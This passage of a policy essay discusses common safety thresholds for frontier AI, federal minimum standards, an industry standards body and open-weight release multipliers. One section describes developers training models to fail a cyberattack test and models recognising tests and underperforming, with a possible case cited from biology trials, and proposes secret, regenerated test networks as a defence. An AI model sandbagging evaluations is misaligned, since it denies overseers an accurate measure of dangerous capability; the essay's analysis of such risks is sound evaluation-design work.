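| Government hazard scale | Yes | Yes | Left for the agencies to devise | Yes |

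A more modest proposal from ARI (2026), a Washington advocacy group, would let companies keep their own frameworks but hold each framework to minimum federal standards. How comparable the frameworks became would depend on whether those standards included a test.

ARI also complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using unspecified criteria. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House has a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it. Officials may therefore already be able to compare companies, but everyone else has to infer the standard by looking at which models are released.

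### Is it too early to fix a threshold?

The usual argument against common thresholds is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are, which is also the argument for flexible disclosure laws. Some choices also involve trade-offs. For example, the Frontier Model Forum found drawbacks in both fixed and moving baselines, and a common rule would have to pick one and impose its drawbacks on everyone.

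Those who favour acting now reply that rules can be revised later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonising frameworks, agreeing on safeguards today and strengthening them as capabilities grow. A common minimum standard also leaves room for experiment, because companies may add stricter thresholds and tests of their own.

This is more convincing in some domains than in others. In cybersecurity, a repeatable test exists, and developers would lose little by sharing it, even if a better one came along next year. In biology, a threshold chosen now would be mostly a guess, and a bad one could do harm by letting a company announce that its model was below it. It would probably be sensible to standardize the cybersecurity test, publish the rate of AI progress for every company, and fund the missing measurements in biology.

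### Training to the test

When a test result determines what a company may do, the company has a reason to influence it. Unlike in most AI benchmarks, a low score benefits the developer here, so it could train its model to fail on AISI's network while leaving it able to attack similar ones. A model could also underperform without anyone intending it. Anterola and colleagues point out that recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and might underperform for that reason. They mention this as one possible explanation for Claude Opus 4.6 appearing less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's biology trials, though the trials were so small that chance could also explain the difference.

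An outside tester could keep the network secret and build new versions with the same kinds of weakness in different places, so that developers couldn't train for a particular layout. But a new version may be harder than the last, and a model's result would then depend on when it was tested. The tester could check for this by running a few older models on each new version. If they did as well as before, the versions would be about equally hard.

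Secrecy also limits what the public can check, so readers would have to trust the tester. That seems acceptable if the tester is independent and publishes the budget, the number of attempts and the results for every model. It would be much less acceptable if the companies being tested also controlled the test.

### Large firms writing the rules

That worry applies to the planned standards authority. Its three founders compete with Meta and many smaller developers of open-weight models, and they would write the criteria that decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and most open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments but could come under the standards once their models are capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would become a barrier to entry, set by firms that can easily afford the tests. Zuckerberg, like the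 founders, has a commercial interest in the outcome. He reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Much could depend on who sets the release multipliers. With the figures that Anterola and colleagues use, a downloadable model adds over 400 times as much harm as the same model offered only to vetted customers. Under a limit based on those figures, a company that sells access could keep its model on the market by vetting customers, but a developer that gives its model away would have no equivalent option. Both multipliers are guesses, and if the founders chose them, rivals could fairly suspect the founders of favoring themselves.

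Open weights may still pose a real danger, because a company can block a customer or improve a filter after release but can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Exempting open models from a common minimum standard would therefore leave a large gap in it. A fairer arrangement would apply the same capability test to everyone, publish the evidence for any multiplier, and give the final say to people who don't work for the companies. The accounting boards had that independence, since the companies that used their standards could lobby them but didn't control the text.

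The three founding companies seem to want more than a private industry body. Their chief executives have each published a plan for outside testing before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, though they disagree about how much power Washington should have over that body. Critics such as Bill Gates, whom Stan cites, say self-regulation is not enough for AI. A voluntary body could still help with the test, since the companies' engineers know more about it than most officials. It is poorly suited to setting the consequence, because its members would be deciding when to stop selling their own products.
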